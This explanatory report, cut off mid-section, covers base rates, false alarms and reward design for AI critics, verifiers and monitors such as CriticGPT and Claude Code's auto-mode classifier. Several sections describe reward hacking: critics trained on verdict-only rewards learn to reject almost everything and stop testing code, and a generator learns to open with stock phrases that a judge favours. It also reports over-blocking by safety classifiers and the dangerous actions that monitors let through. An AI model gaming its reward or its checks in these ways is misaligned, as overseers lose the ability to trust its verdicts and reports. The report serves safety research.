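# Base rates and false alarms in training AI critics and monitors

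## What critics and monitors do, and why the share of flawed outputs matters

An AI critic is a model that reads the output of another model, called the generator, and reports any flaws it finds. The output might be an answer or a piece of code. A monitor is a model or a simpler classifier that watches a generator's outputs or actions while the system is in use and raises an alarm on some of them. Developers build critics and monitors because generators produce far more than people can check, and because people often overlook the mistakes that remain in a strong generator's work. How far to trust a verdict depends as much on the share of outputs that are flawed as on how good the critic is. The same critic's objections can be right 95% of the time in one job and wrong more than 99% of the time in another where flaws are much rarer.

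*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early and clear example of a critic, which OpenAI made from GPT-4. CriticGPT takes a question and an answer and writes a critique that quotes passages of the answer and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT is asked for a Python function that opens files only inside a directory called /safedir. Its answer checks whether the file's path starts with that name, and CriticGPT comments that a directory with a similar name, or a symbolic link, would get past the check. This comment is an objection, a claim that an output has a flaw. The opposite verdict is an endorsement, which a critic can give simply by raising no objection. Some objections are nitpicks, which are true but too minor to be worth the reader's time, and some report invented flaws, which do not exist. McAleese and colleagues found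 that longer critiques tend to catch more real problems but are also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented flaws.

### Who acts on a verdict

OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare several responses to the same prompt, a separate model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the chatbot toward responses with high predicted ratings. Raters miss mistakes, so OpenAI gave them critiques written by a model called CriticGPT. In the experiments, contractors writing a review found the critic's comments already on the form and could keep, edit or delete them. They often deleted some and less often added new ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a second rater preferred the reviews of these human-machine teams to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time. However, raters sometimes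 made labelling mistakes after reading about a bug that was not there.

Often no person stands in between, and the verdict itself becomes the reward in training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of automatic rewards and their errors. In the usual arrangement the generator writes a group of responses to one prompt, a verifier gives each response a reward *r* of 1 (accept) or 0 (reject), and the training algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

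$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

Here *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Training makes responses with a positive advantage *A* more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two responses out of eight, those two get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

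This calculation doesn't include whether an output is actually correct, so the algorithm reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, the judge tended to accept responses that opened with stock phrases for introducing reasoning, and 94.26% of the generator's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". The model being trained can also be a critic. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with a reward for critiques that raters would like, and choosing such a reward creates its own problems.

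Monitors more often act directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer, and in its "auto mode" a classifier checks the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages, a fast filter told to err toward blocking and a slower check that reasons about the flagged actions. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another route, so a needless block usually leads to just one retry. False alarms can be more disruptive elsewhere. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model, a classifier diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model, because the company feared that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, and announces an update that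 cut the diversions by about 85% in its tests.

### Four rates and Bayes' rule

Suppose that every output is either flawed or sound, and that the critic either objects to it or endorses it. The base rate, *b*, is the share of outputs that are flawed. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of flawed outputs that the critic objects to. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound outputs that it objects to. Precision is the share of the critic's objections that are made to flawed outputs.

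The hit rate and the false-alarm rate describe a critic's behaviour on outputs of known quality, so a tester can measure them on examples with an answer key. Someone who receives an objection knows the critic's verdict but not whether the output is flawed. That person needs the critic's precision, the share of its objections that are right, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule. The base rate times the hit rate gives the proportion of all outputs that receive a right objection, and the share of sound outputs times the false-alarm rate gives the proportion that receive a wrong one. Precision is the first proportion divided by the sum of the two.

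$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

The chance that an endorsed output really is sound follows in the same way:

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{endorsement}) = \frac{(1-b)(1-f)}{(1-b)(1-f) + b\,(1-h)}$$

There is a shortcut for mental arithmetic. An objection multiplies the odds that the output is flawed by *h*/*f*, whatever those odds were before.

People are bad at this calculation. The medical paper *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of breast cancers and gives a false positive for 9% of women without cancer, in a population where 1% have the disease. A positive result then means cancer only about 9% of the time, and studies have repeatedly found that most physicians do not know how to work this out. People do better when such problems use whole-number counts. A meta-analysis of 35 studies, cited in *Tversky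 and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, found performance of about 24% with counts and 4% with probabilities.

### One critic in two settings

Suppose a critic with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% reviews two sets of outputs. The first has 1,000 outputs, of which 70% are flawed, as might happen with hard problems and a weak generator. The second has 100,000 outputs, of which 0.1% are flawed, which is closer to what a monitor sees when it watches ordinary traffic for rare violations.

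| | 70% flawed (1,000 outputs) | 0.1% flawed (100,000 outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the critic catches | 560 | 80 |
| Flaws it misses | 140 | 20 |
| False alarms | 30 | 9,990 |
| Sound outputs it endorses | 270 | 89,910 |
| Share of objections that are right | 95% | 0.8% |
| Share of endorsements that are right | 66% | 99.98% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 83% | 90% |

Where flaws are common, an objection is nearly always right, but it raises the probability of a flaw only from 70% to 95% because a flaw was already likely. An endorsement changes the probability more, raising the chance that the output is sound from 30% to 66%. Endorsements make up 41% of this critic's verdicts and carry about 49% of the information in them, by Shannon's measure. A developer who looks only at the quality of the objections therefore ignores about half of that information.

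*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies rejection sampling, in which a generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. With unlimited tries, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the share of acceptances that are right. Lu and colleagues call the improvement over the generator's accuracy the "verifier gain". For the critic in the table, it is 36 percentage points at a base rate of 70% and less than a tenth of a point at 0.1%. In tests on 144 pairs of generators and verifiers, with up to ten tries per problem, the measured improvements followed the prediction more closely as the number of tries grew.

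A critic that objects to everything catches every flaw. At a base rate of 70%, 70% of its verdicts are right, only 13 points behind the real critic, yet readers learn nothing from its objections. An uninformed critic like this, which gives every output the same verdict, is a good test for any method of scoring critics. If it scores well, the score mostly reflects the base rate.

When one output in a thousand is flawed, 100,000 outputs contain 100 flaws. The critic still catches 80 of them, but it also raises 9,990 mistaken objections. It is right less often than a critic that never objects, which would be right 99.9% of the time. Catching every flaw would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.1%, with the hit rate unchanged, would raise it to 44%. Anthropic's auto mode makes a similar trade. Its slower stage reduces the false-alarm rate on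 real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17% (on a small sample of 52 real cases).

False alarms also wear out the people who have to answer them. Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs commands or changes files, much like a monitor that flags nearly everything. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the company's study of 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They had less to lose in a test environment than someone with a real codebase, so these rates may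 be too low, but the decline is what one would expect if people learn that the prompts are almost always harmless.

A training algorithm does not get fatigued in this way, but false alarms still outnumber real flaws in the judgments it learns from. Suppose the critic in the table judges groups of eight responses, each with a 0.1% chance of a flaw, and that its errors are independent. Fewer than one group in a hundred contains a flawed response, while 57% of groups contain at least one false alarm. Nearly all the differences in reward that the algorithm learns from are therefore mistakes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down, because they tend to average out. But if the errors follow a pattern, the generator can learn from that pattern. For example, if the critic objects to sound answers in a certain format, the generator can learn to avoid the format.

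Whether a critic's objections or its endorsements deserve more trust also depends on the base rate. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents a training method that assumes rejections are much more reliable than acceptances. For explicit constraints, such as a required output format, this assumption is safe at any base rate, because a broken constraint is a flaw, while a satisfied one proves little about the rest of the answer. Where no such check exists, the method uses a language model to search for errors, and the paper acknowledges that this model may reject valid solutions. The assumption then holds only if flaws are reasonably common. For the critic in the table, objections and endorsements are each right six times in seven when three outputs in seven are flawed. When a smaller share is flawed, endorsements are more reliable.

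The example simplifies by holding the critic's two rates fixed while the base rate changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. So as a generator improves, its flaws can become both rarer and harder to catch. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a fall in the hit rate from 68% to 17% would cut the force of an objection, *h*/*f*, from 6.8 to 1.7.

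Overall accuracy can hide such a decline. In *CLUE*'s tests (2025), GPT-4o as a judge recognised only 34.4% of the wrong solutions that Polaris-4B, a capable small model, gave to problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. This had a limited effect on the judge's overall accuracy because a capable model produces fewer wrong solutions to misjudge. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests sixteen small models as judges, partly on answers from a model that gets 95.45% of a grade-school mathematics benchmark right. A judge that approved all those answers without reading them would be 95.45% accurate.

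### Opposite meanings of "false positive"

In monitoring, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is an alarm at something harmless. Anthropic uses the term this way for both auto mode and its biology classifiers. Papers on answer verification often count acceptance as the positive. For Lu and colleagues, the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and for Gupta and Joshi, a false positive is a reward for an incorrect response. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of correct and flawed solutions with expert annotations, also treats correct solutions as the positive class. This convention changes related terms as well, so a false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects rather than a problem that a monitor misses.

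| Plain term | Usual name in monitoring | Frequent name in answer verification |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | True positive rate, or recall | True negative rate |
| False alarm | False positive | False negative |
| Missed flaw | False negative | False positive |
| Share of objections that are right | Precision | Negative predictive value |

Confusing the two meanings of "false positive" can do real damage. Gupta and Joshi report that one mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, had a false-positive rate of only 2.0% in a test with artificially corrupted answers, but it rejected 39.2% of the correct responses. Someone from monitoring would take the 2.0% to mean that the model rarely objects to sound outputs. In this report, a false alarm is always an objection to a sound output and a missed flaw is always an endorsement of a flawed one, so the model missed 2.0% of flaws and had a false-alarm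 rate of 39.2%.

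## Why rewarding objections produces needless ones

Suppose a developer trains a critic with a simple reward. The critic gains one point for an objection that a judge accepts, loses *c* points for an objection that the judge rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. The judge could be a person, another model or an answer key. If *p* is the chance that the judge will accept an objection, the average reward for objecting is

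$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is above zero, and therefore better than silence, whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty for failed objections, objecting always increases the critic's expected reward. With a penalty of 1, it does so only when the chance of success is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, only when the chance is above 75%.

Assume for now that the judge is always right, so *p* is the chance of a flaw. At a base rate of 70%, an uninformed critic does best by objecting to everything unless the penalty *c* is above 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. With a penalty of 1, it would earn an average of 0.4 points per output without reading any.

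Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers rely on the same calculation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies it to models that can answer a question or reply "I don't know". If a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the right penalty for a mistake is *t*/(1−*t*). For a threshold of 75%, that is 3 points. The paper mistakenly gives 2, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which makes answering worthwhile above 80% confidence. A developer can get the same effect without a penalty by rewarding "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, the threshold is again 75%.

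A real critic has some information about each output, so the rule applies to the chance of a flaw after the critic has looked. Take the critic from the earlier table, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. At a base rate of 70%, an output it finds no fault with still has a 34% chance of being flawed. If the penalty *c* is below about 0.52, the critic earns more by objecting to these outputs too, so the reward favours objecting whatever it finds. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% of the critic's objections are right, and any penalty above 0.008 makes constant silence the best policy. A penalty of 1 would therefore work well at the 70% base rate but silence the critic at 0.1%.

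Judges also make mistakes. If the judge accepts every right objection and a third of the wrong ones, an uninformed critic at a base rate of 70% will have 80% of its objections accepted, and the penalty has to be above 4 to stop it from objecting. Nearly every piece of work also has some minor flaw to nitpick, so if the judge accepts any true complaint, *p* is close to 1 and no ordinary penalty will discourage objecting.

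### Critics that learned to reject nearly everything

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained small models to critique solutions to mathematics problems and end with a verdict of true or false. The reward depended only on whether the verdict matched the answer key. A correct endorsement earned as much as a correct objection, so a critic that can't tell right solutions from wrong ones would do best by always giving the more common verdict. About 75% of the solutions in one training set were wrong, and the model quickly came to call almost everything wrong. Yang and colleagues fixed this by sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers, so that rejecting everything earned no more than guessing at random.

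*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a model that judges solutions to programming problems and can run code to test them. Faulty programs made up 85% of its training set. In a trial run that rewarded only the verdict, the reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%. The model was collecting reward for giving the common verdict and had largely stopped testing the programs, with its tool calls falling from 4.9 per program to fewer than one.

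Their solution was to reward evidence. A correct verdict of "faulty" earns only 0.05 points by itself, and most of the remaining reward depends on producing an input that makes the program fail. A correct verdict of "accepted" earns the full point, because no single test can prove that a program is sound. This removes the incentive to reject blindly but creates a smaller incentive to approve blindly. On the training set, calling every program faulty without evidence would earn about 0.04 points per program, while accepting every program would earn 0.15.

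Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still guess "accepted", and they tried deducting half a point for accepting a faulty program. On harder problems, this raised the share of "accepted" verdicts that were right from 78% to 81%, but it raised the false-alarm rate from 23% to 37%. They left the deduction out. Even so, the final model's verdicts were right 87% of the time, up from 71% before training, on a benchmark where rejecting everything would score 67%.

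Critics can object needlessly even when nobody has rewarded them for it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often reject correct code when asked only whether it meets the requirements. Asking them to also explain the verdict and suggest a correction made their judgments worse, possibly because asking for a correction implies that the code needs one.

### Why long lists score well

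A critique usually contains several comments, and a critic can raise its chance of catching a bug by making more of them. Suppose each comment independently has a 15% chance of catching a particular bug and a 40% chance of being spurious (a nitpick or an invented flaw). Five comments then catch the bug 56% of the time and include at least one spurious comment 92% of the time.

The table also shows the average reward under two ways of penalising spurious comments. Both give one point for catching the bug. The first deducts half a point if the critique contains any spurious comments, and the second deducts half a point for each one.

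| Comments | Finds the bug | Has a spurious comment | Reward, one deduction per critique | Reward, one deduction per spurious comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 40% | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 39% | 78% | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | +0.10 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 80% | 99% | +0.31 | −1.20 |

If a critique receives the same deduction however many spurious comments it contains, making one comment scores worse than making none, but making ten scores much better, because spurious comments after the first add no penalty. Deducting for each spurious comment removes the advantage of making many comments.

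Checklists can have a similar weakness. *Sphinx* (2026) trains a model to review proposed code changes and rewards reviews for covering the items on a checklist. The paper warns that longer comments may satisfy more items and so inflate the reward.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT is from 2024, and today's models are far stronger, but the work behind it is still unusually informative about these incentives. Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques in 2022. To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues added reinforcement learning from human ratings, and much of their training data was code with deliberately inserted flaws.

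To make these examples, contractors took code written by ChatGPT, added a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. In one illustration, a Python function that should create several separate lists instead returns the same list several times, so a change to one list changes them all. One critique of this code is that the list is shared, and another is that the function's name is not very descriptive. OpenAI also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries, which made the bugs harder to find.

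The contractor who had planted the bug then ranked four critiques, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train the critic, as it does with its chatbots.

Unmodified code would have been cheaper to collect, but contractors found critiques of it harder to judge. Without a known bug to look for, they could struggle to check obscure claims or notice what a critique had missed, and writing style could sway them. Much of the unmodified code also had no serious flaw. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse at catching both seeded and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better, which would have made the reward model worse. They measured the difference using only GPT-4 as the grader, so this evidence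 is weaker than their comparisons with human raters.

A drawback of seeding is that it raises the base rate of flaws in training. The paper describes seeded examples as the large majority of the training data, although the token counts in its appendix imply that they made up about 56% of the answers. Every seeded example contains a flaw, so these examples give the critic no practice in recognising sound code. Seeded bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to catch, and the critic learned to overlook many kinds of error that were rare among the seeded bugs.

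### Catching more bugs and inventing more

Contractors gave each critique separate ratings from 1 to 7 for whether it caught the seeded bug, missed any clear and severe problem, contained at least one nitpick, and contained at least one "fake problem", or invented flaw. They also rated its concision and overall quality. The reward model learned from the overall rating, in which contractors were told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

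In the separate ratings, models that invented flaws more often were also more likely to catch real bugs, whether seeded or natural. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between precision and recall (the hit rate).

Yet training did not make CriticGPT more prone to needless objections. It produced fewer nitpicks and invented flaws than ChatGPT, and OpenAI says this is partly why contractors preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs. CriticGPT still nitpicked and invented flaws much more often than human reviewers did.

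Reinforcement learning alone, with a reward based on people's overall ratings, pushed the critic toward saying less. More of its comments were right, but it caught fewer problems, and on natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. Part of that gap may be because OpenAI trained ChatGPT with much more computing power. The critic had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale.

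To recover some of the missed bugs, McAleese and colleagues added a search at the time of use. The program forces the model to begin a comment by quoting part of the answer, and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each to begin another comment, and repeats the process for four rounds. This yields 28 candidate critiques, from which it picks the one with the highest value of

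$$\text{reward-model score} + k \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

The number *k* is a bonus for length, so a longer critique wins only if each extra comment lowers the reward model's score by less than *k* on average. A developer can make the same trained critic more or less aggressive by changing *k*. The four settings in the experiment produced an average of two to five comments, and the longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more spurious claims. Teams of a person and CriticGPT achieved a better balance than CriticGPT could reach alone at any setting. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT, because finding out would require collecting data separately for each one.

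### The test on "flawless" answers

OpenAI also ran the critic, without the search, on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor concluded that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly.

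The 24% covers only answers the critic objected to, while the 6% comes from re-rating "flawless" answers in general. If 6% is the base rate and the contractors' judgments were correct, the odds of a serious flaw were about five times as high when the critic objected. The critic would then be useful for choosing which answers to check again, even though roughly three in four objections did not lead to a large downgrade.

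However, a critique may help contractors notice flaws they would otherwise miss, or it may be persuasive and mislead them. The experiment cannot separate these effects because it had no answer key. In another experiment that had one, contractors had to choose the correct program from two solutions to a difficult competition problem, and the critiques did not significantly help them.

### Do people reward harshness?

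If people think harsh reviewers are more competent, training on people's ratings could reward harshness for its own sake. Teresa Amabile tested this perception in 1983. In one experiment, 55 students read excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews by the same reviewer, whose name Amabile had removed (Clive Thompson, quoted in The Dish, 2014). She also edited excerpts to make them more positive or more negative while keeping the content the same. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, readers liked negative reviewers less but saw them as more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges considered the positive review better and more forceful.

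Kim and Goodman (2023), in *Are Critics More Credible?*, found the opposite for consumer reviews. Across twelve studies, people generally considered negative reviewers less credible, apparently because they expected reviews to be positive. In a study of vacuum cleaner reviews, credibility ratings averaged 3.60 for a negative reviewer and 4.41 for a positive one. When participants had less reason to expect positive reviews, the ratings did not differ significantly (4.22 for negative and 4.07 for positive). People who open a report from a bug-finding tool presumably expect complaints, so they may not discount a harsh critic in this way.

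*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) offers newer evidence about AI critiques. It describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one AI review alongside the human ones. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference reviewers rated reviews on a five-point scale. They rated the AI reviews 0.48 points higher than the human ones for overall thoroughness and 0.67 points higher for finding technical errors, but also 0.38 points higher for putting too much emphasis on minor issues. This could mean that readers reward long, critical reviews even when they notice nitpicking, but the AI reviews may simply have found more real errors. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI, and they chose whether to take part.

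Asking experts to judge each criticism separately gives a better idea of what readers are rewarding. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged first whether a criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and finally whether it had enough evidence. An AI reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers in the study made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often significant. Inflating minor issues was one of the three main sources of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms. The study limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged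 8.8, so the result does not show how the AI would do with longer lists.

None of these experiments varied the harshness of an AI critique while keeping its content the same, so it remains unclear how much raters reward harshness when they train a critic. CriticGPT became more conservative, which suggests that such a preference, if it exists, need not dominate when raters are instructed to mark down nitpicks.

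### Critics that approve too readily

Many automatic judges have the opposite fault and object too rarely. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, language models that write out their judgments mostly err by accepting wrong answers, while model-written tests and rules that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right ones. A developer who assumes that every critic is too harsh could therefore make a lenient one even more lenient.

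The training method matters too. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic to detect errors before training it to give helpful feedback. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains one model both to solve problems and to critique its own reasoning. After learning from written examples, the model called only 4% of its answers wrong when 27% were. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answers and their format brought the share of wrong answers it caught to 21%, and adding a reward for the critiques raised that share to 43%. The model then called 21% of all its answers wrong, much closer to the true figure of 29%.

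## Defining a flaw, measuring how common flaws are, and choosing training examples

A generator's base rate depends on what counts as a flaw, although the calculations so far have treated it as fixed. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists from 22 organisations grade 2,709 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 81% of the answers had some issue and 45% had at least one significant issue. A fifth had a significant problem with accuracy, such as made-up or outdated information. A developer could also count only failures to meet one requirement, such as citing sources that support the answer. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of the answers.

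The table applies these four definitions to the critic from the earlier examples, which has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The last column shows how large the penalty for a failed objection must be before an uninformed critic stops gaining by objecting to everything.

| What counts as a flaw | Base rate | Share of objections that are right | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any issue | 81% | 97% | 4.3 |
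| Any significant issue | 45% | 87% | 0.8 |
| A significant sourcing failure | 31% | 78% | 0.45 |
| A significant accuracy problem | 20% | 67% | 0.25 |

The critic performs worse for a user who defines flaws differently than it was trained to. Suppose it has learned to object to any issue, with the same two rates, and catches serious and trivial issues equally often. For a user who cares only about significant accuracy problems, 24% of its objections are right and its false-alarm rate is 63%.

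The measured rate of flaws also depends on which outputs are checked. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), which trains a small classifier to find errors in medical reasoning, counts a step as incorrect only if it contains a knowledge error when judged on its own. Even under this narrow definition, 26.0% of steps were incorrect in the training set, 22.1% in one test set, and 36.4% in another test set made up of questions the model often got wrong.

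### Yes/no labels and severity grades

A yes/no label builds one definition of a flaw into the data. If a developer later decides that small omissions shouldn't count, someone has to label everything again. With severity grades, the developer can choose the cutoff after labeling. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), labelers marked each criticism as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. If a reward added up these severities, a critic could make up for missing a critical flaw by reporting about eight minor ones.

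A detector's measured precision can depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a detector for small bugs in Python code, ran it on open-source projects, and inspected 100 of its warnings about wrong operators. Six warnings pointed to bugs, 14 were mistaken, and the other 80 concerned code that was poorly written or broke Python's conventions without being a bug. The detector's precision was therefore 6% if only bugs count as flaws, and 86% if the other 80 cases count too. When He and colleagues filtered out the complaints about conventions and inspected another 100 warnings, they counted 37 bugs, but also 52 mistaken warnings.

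Severity is also different from confidence. A labeler can be certain about a trivial flaw and unsure about a disastrous one, so a single scale from "fine" to "terrible" mixes two things a developer needs to know separately.

### Judging an answer and writing a critique

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They split the criticism into two tasks, which were to answer yes or no to whether a summary has any flaws and to write a critique. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

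In the training data a "yes" came before every critique, and the researchers forced the model to write one even for a perfect summary, so the existence of a critique was not evidence of a flaw. The probability the model gave to "yes" in the first task served as the judgment of whether the summary was flawed. The model also learned to judge whether a finished critique was valid and helpful, which could filter out bad ones. Separating these tasks lets a developer adjust how readily the system objects without changing how it writes. But a forced critique of a sound summary can only be a nitpick or an invented flaw, and it has to be filtered out using the other judgments.

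On summaries, the models were better at picking the sounder of two answers than at writing critiques that would let a person pick it, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. A critic that objects only when it can explain the flaw will therefore endorse some answers it could have recognised as flawed. On addition and reading comprehension, the models were better at writing the critiques than at picking the answer. Saunders and colleagues used choices between two answers to the same question, rather than accuracy, partly because the generators differed so much in how often their answers were flawed.

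Labelers found no flaws in fewer than 15% of the summaries from the weakest models and in more than 30% of those from the best. But labelers miss some flaws. In an experiment with longer texts, labelers working alone found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries. Labelers who also saw eight critiques written by the same model found flaws in 78%, and they rated the summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6 for those working alone. Most of the added criticisms were minor, but these labelers also found more major and critical flaws. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that labelers found 50% more flaws with the critiques, counting a small omission the same as a critical error.

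To test whether the critiques revealed real flaws or persuaded labelers of false ones, the researchers used summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a flaw known to its writer. Labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The writers judged 73% of the labelers' unaided criticisms valid and 71% of their aided ones, so the critiques did not noticeably lower the quality of the labelers' criticisms. Because all of these summaries were flawed, the test could not measure how often a critique persuades people to reject a sound summary. Saunders and colleagues warn that misleading critiques of good outputs may look just like good critiques of poor outputs.

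Both kinds of labeling error distort the measured base rate. If labelers have a hit rate *h* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of outputs they complain about is

$$q = b\,h + (1-b)\,f$$

Suppose they catch 80% of flaws and complain about 5% of sound outputs. When 70% of outputs are flawed, they report 57.5%, which is too low. When 2% are flawed, they report 6.5%, more than three times the true figure. A developer who knows the labelers' two rates can work backwards:

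$$b = \frac{q-f}{h-f}$$

Estimating those rates requires some outputs whose quality is already known, such as seeded flaws and carefully verified sound answers.

### Standards that shift as flaws become rarer

The formula assumes that labelers apply the same standard throughout, but people's standards can change with what they have recently seen. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters made blue dots rarer for some students, who began to say that purplish dots were blue when they had earlier said they were not. This happened even when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When the experimenters made blue dots more common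 instead, students began to reject dots they had earlier called blue.

The same thing happened with threatening faces and with research proposals. The proposal experiment is the closest to reviewing AI outputs. Participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Feedback can reverse the effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot experiment, but told some people after each answer whether they were right. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people without feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, while people with feedback called fewer of them blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice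 they are saying "yes" less often and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice their false alarms and become more cautious.

This could distort a critic's training data if the generator improves during labeling. Labelers who get no feedback on their accuracy may start to count smaller and smaller problems as flaws. The measured base rate would then fall more slowly than the true one, and a critic trained on the newest labels would learn a stricter standard. Labelers who do get feedback may start to miss real flaws. Participants in these experiments weren't judging AI outputs, but a developer can easily check for the problem by including the same old outputs, unmarked, in each new batch and seeing whether the verdicts on them change.

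The choice of feedback examples also affects labels. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a platform where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images. Participants looked for cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the unlabeled images. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. When 20% of these feedback images were also cancerous, people missed more than a third of the cancerous cells. Raising that share to half reduced misses but increased false alarms, and image classifiers trained on the labels showed the same pattern.

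Adding more labelers does not necessarily help, because they tend to err in the same direction. In an earlier experiment where 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more.

### What each kind of training example teaches

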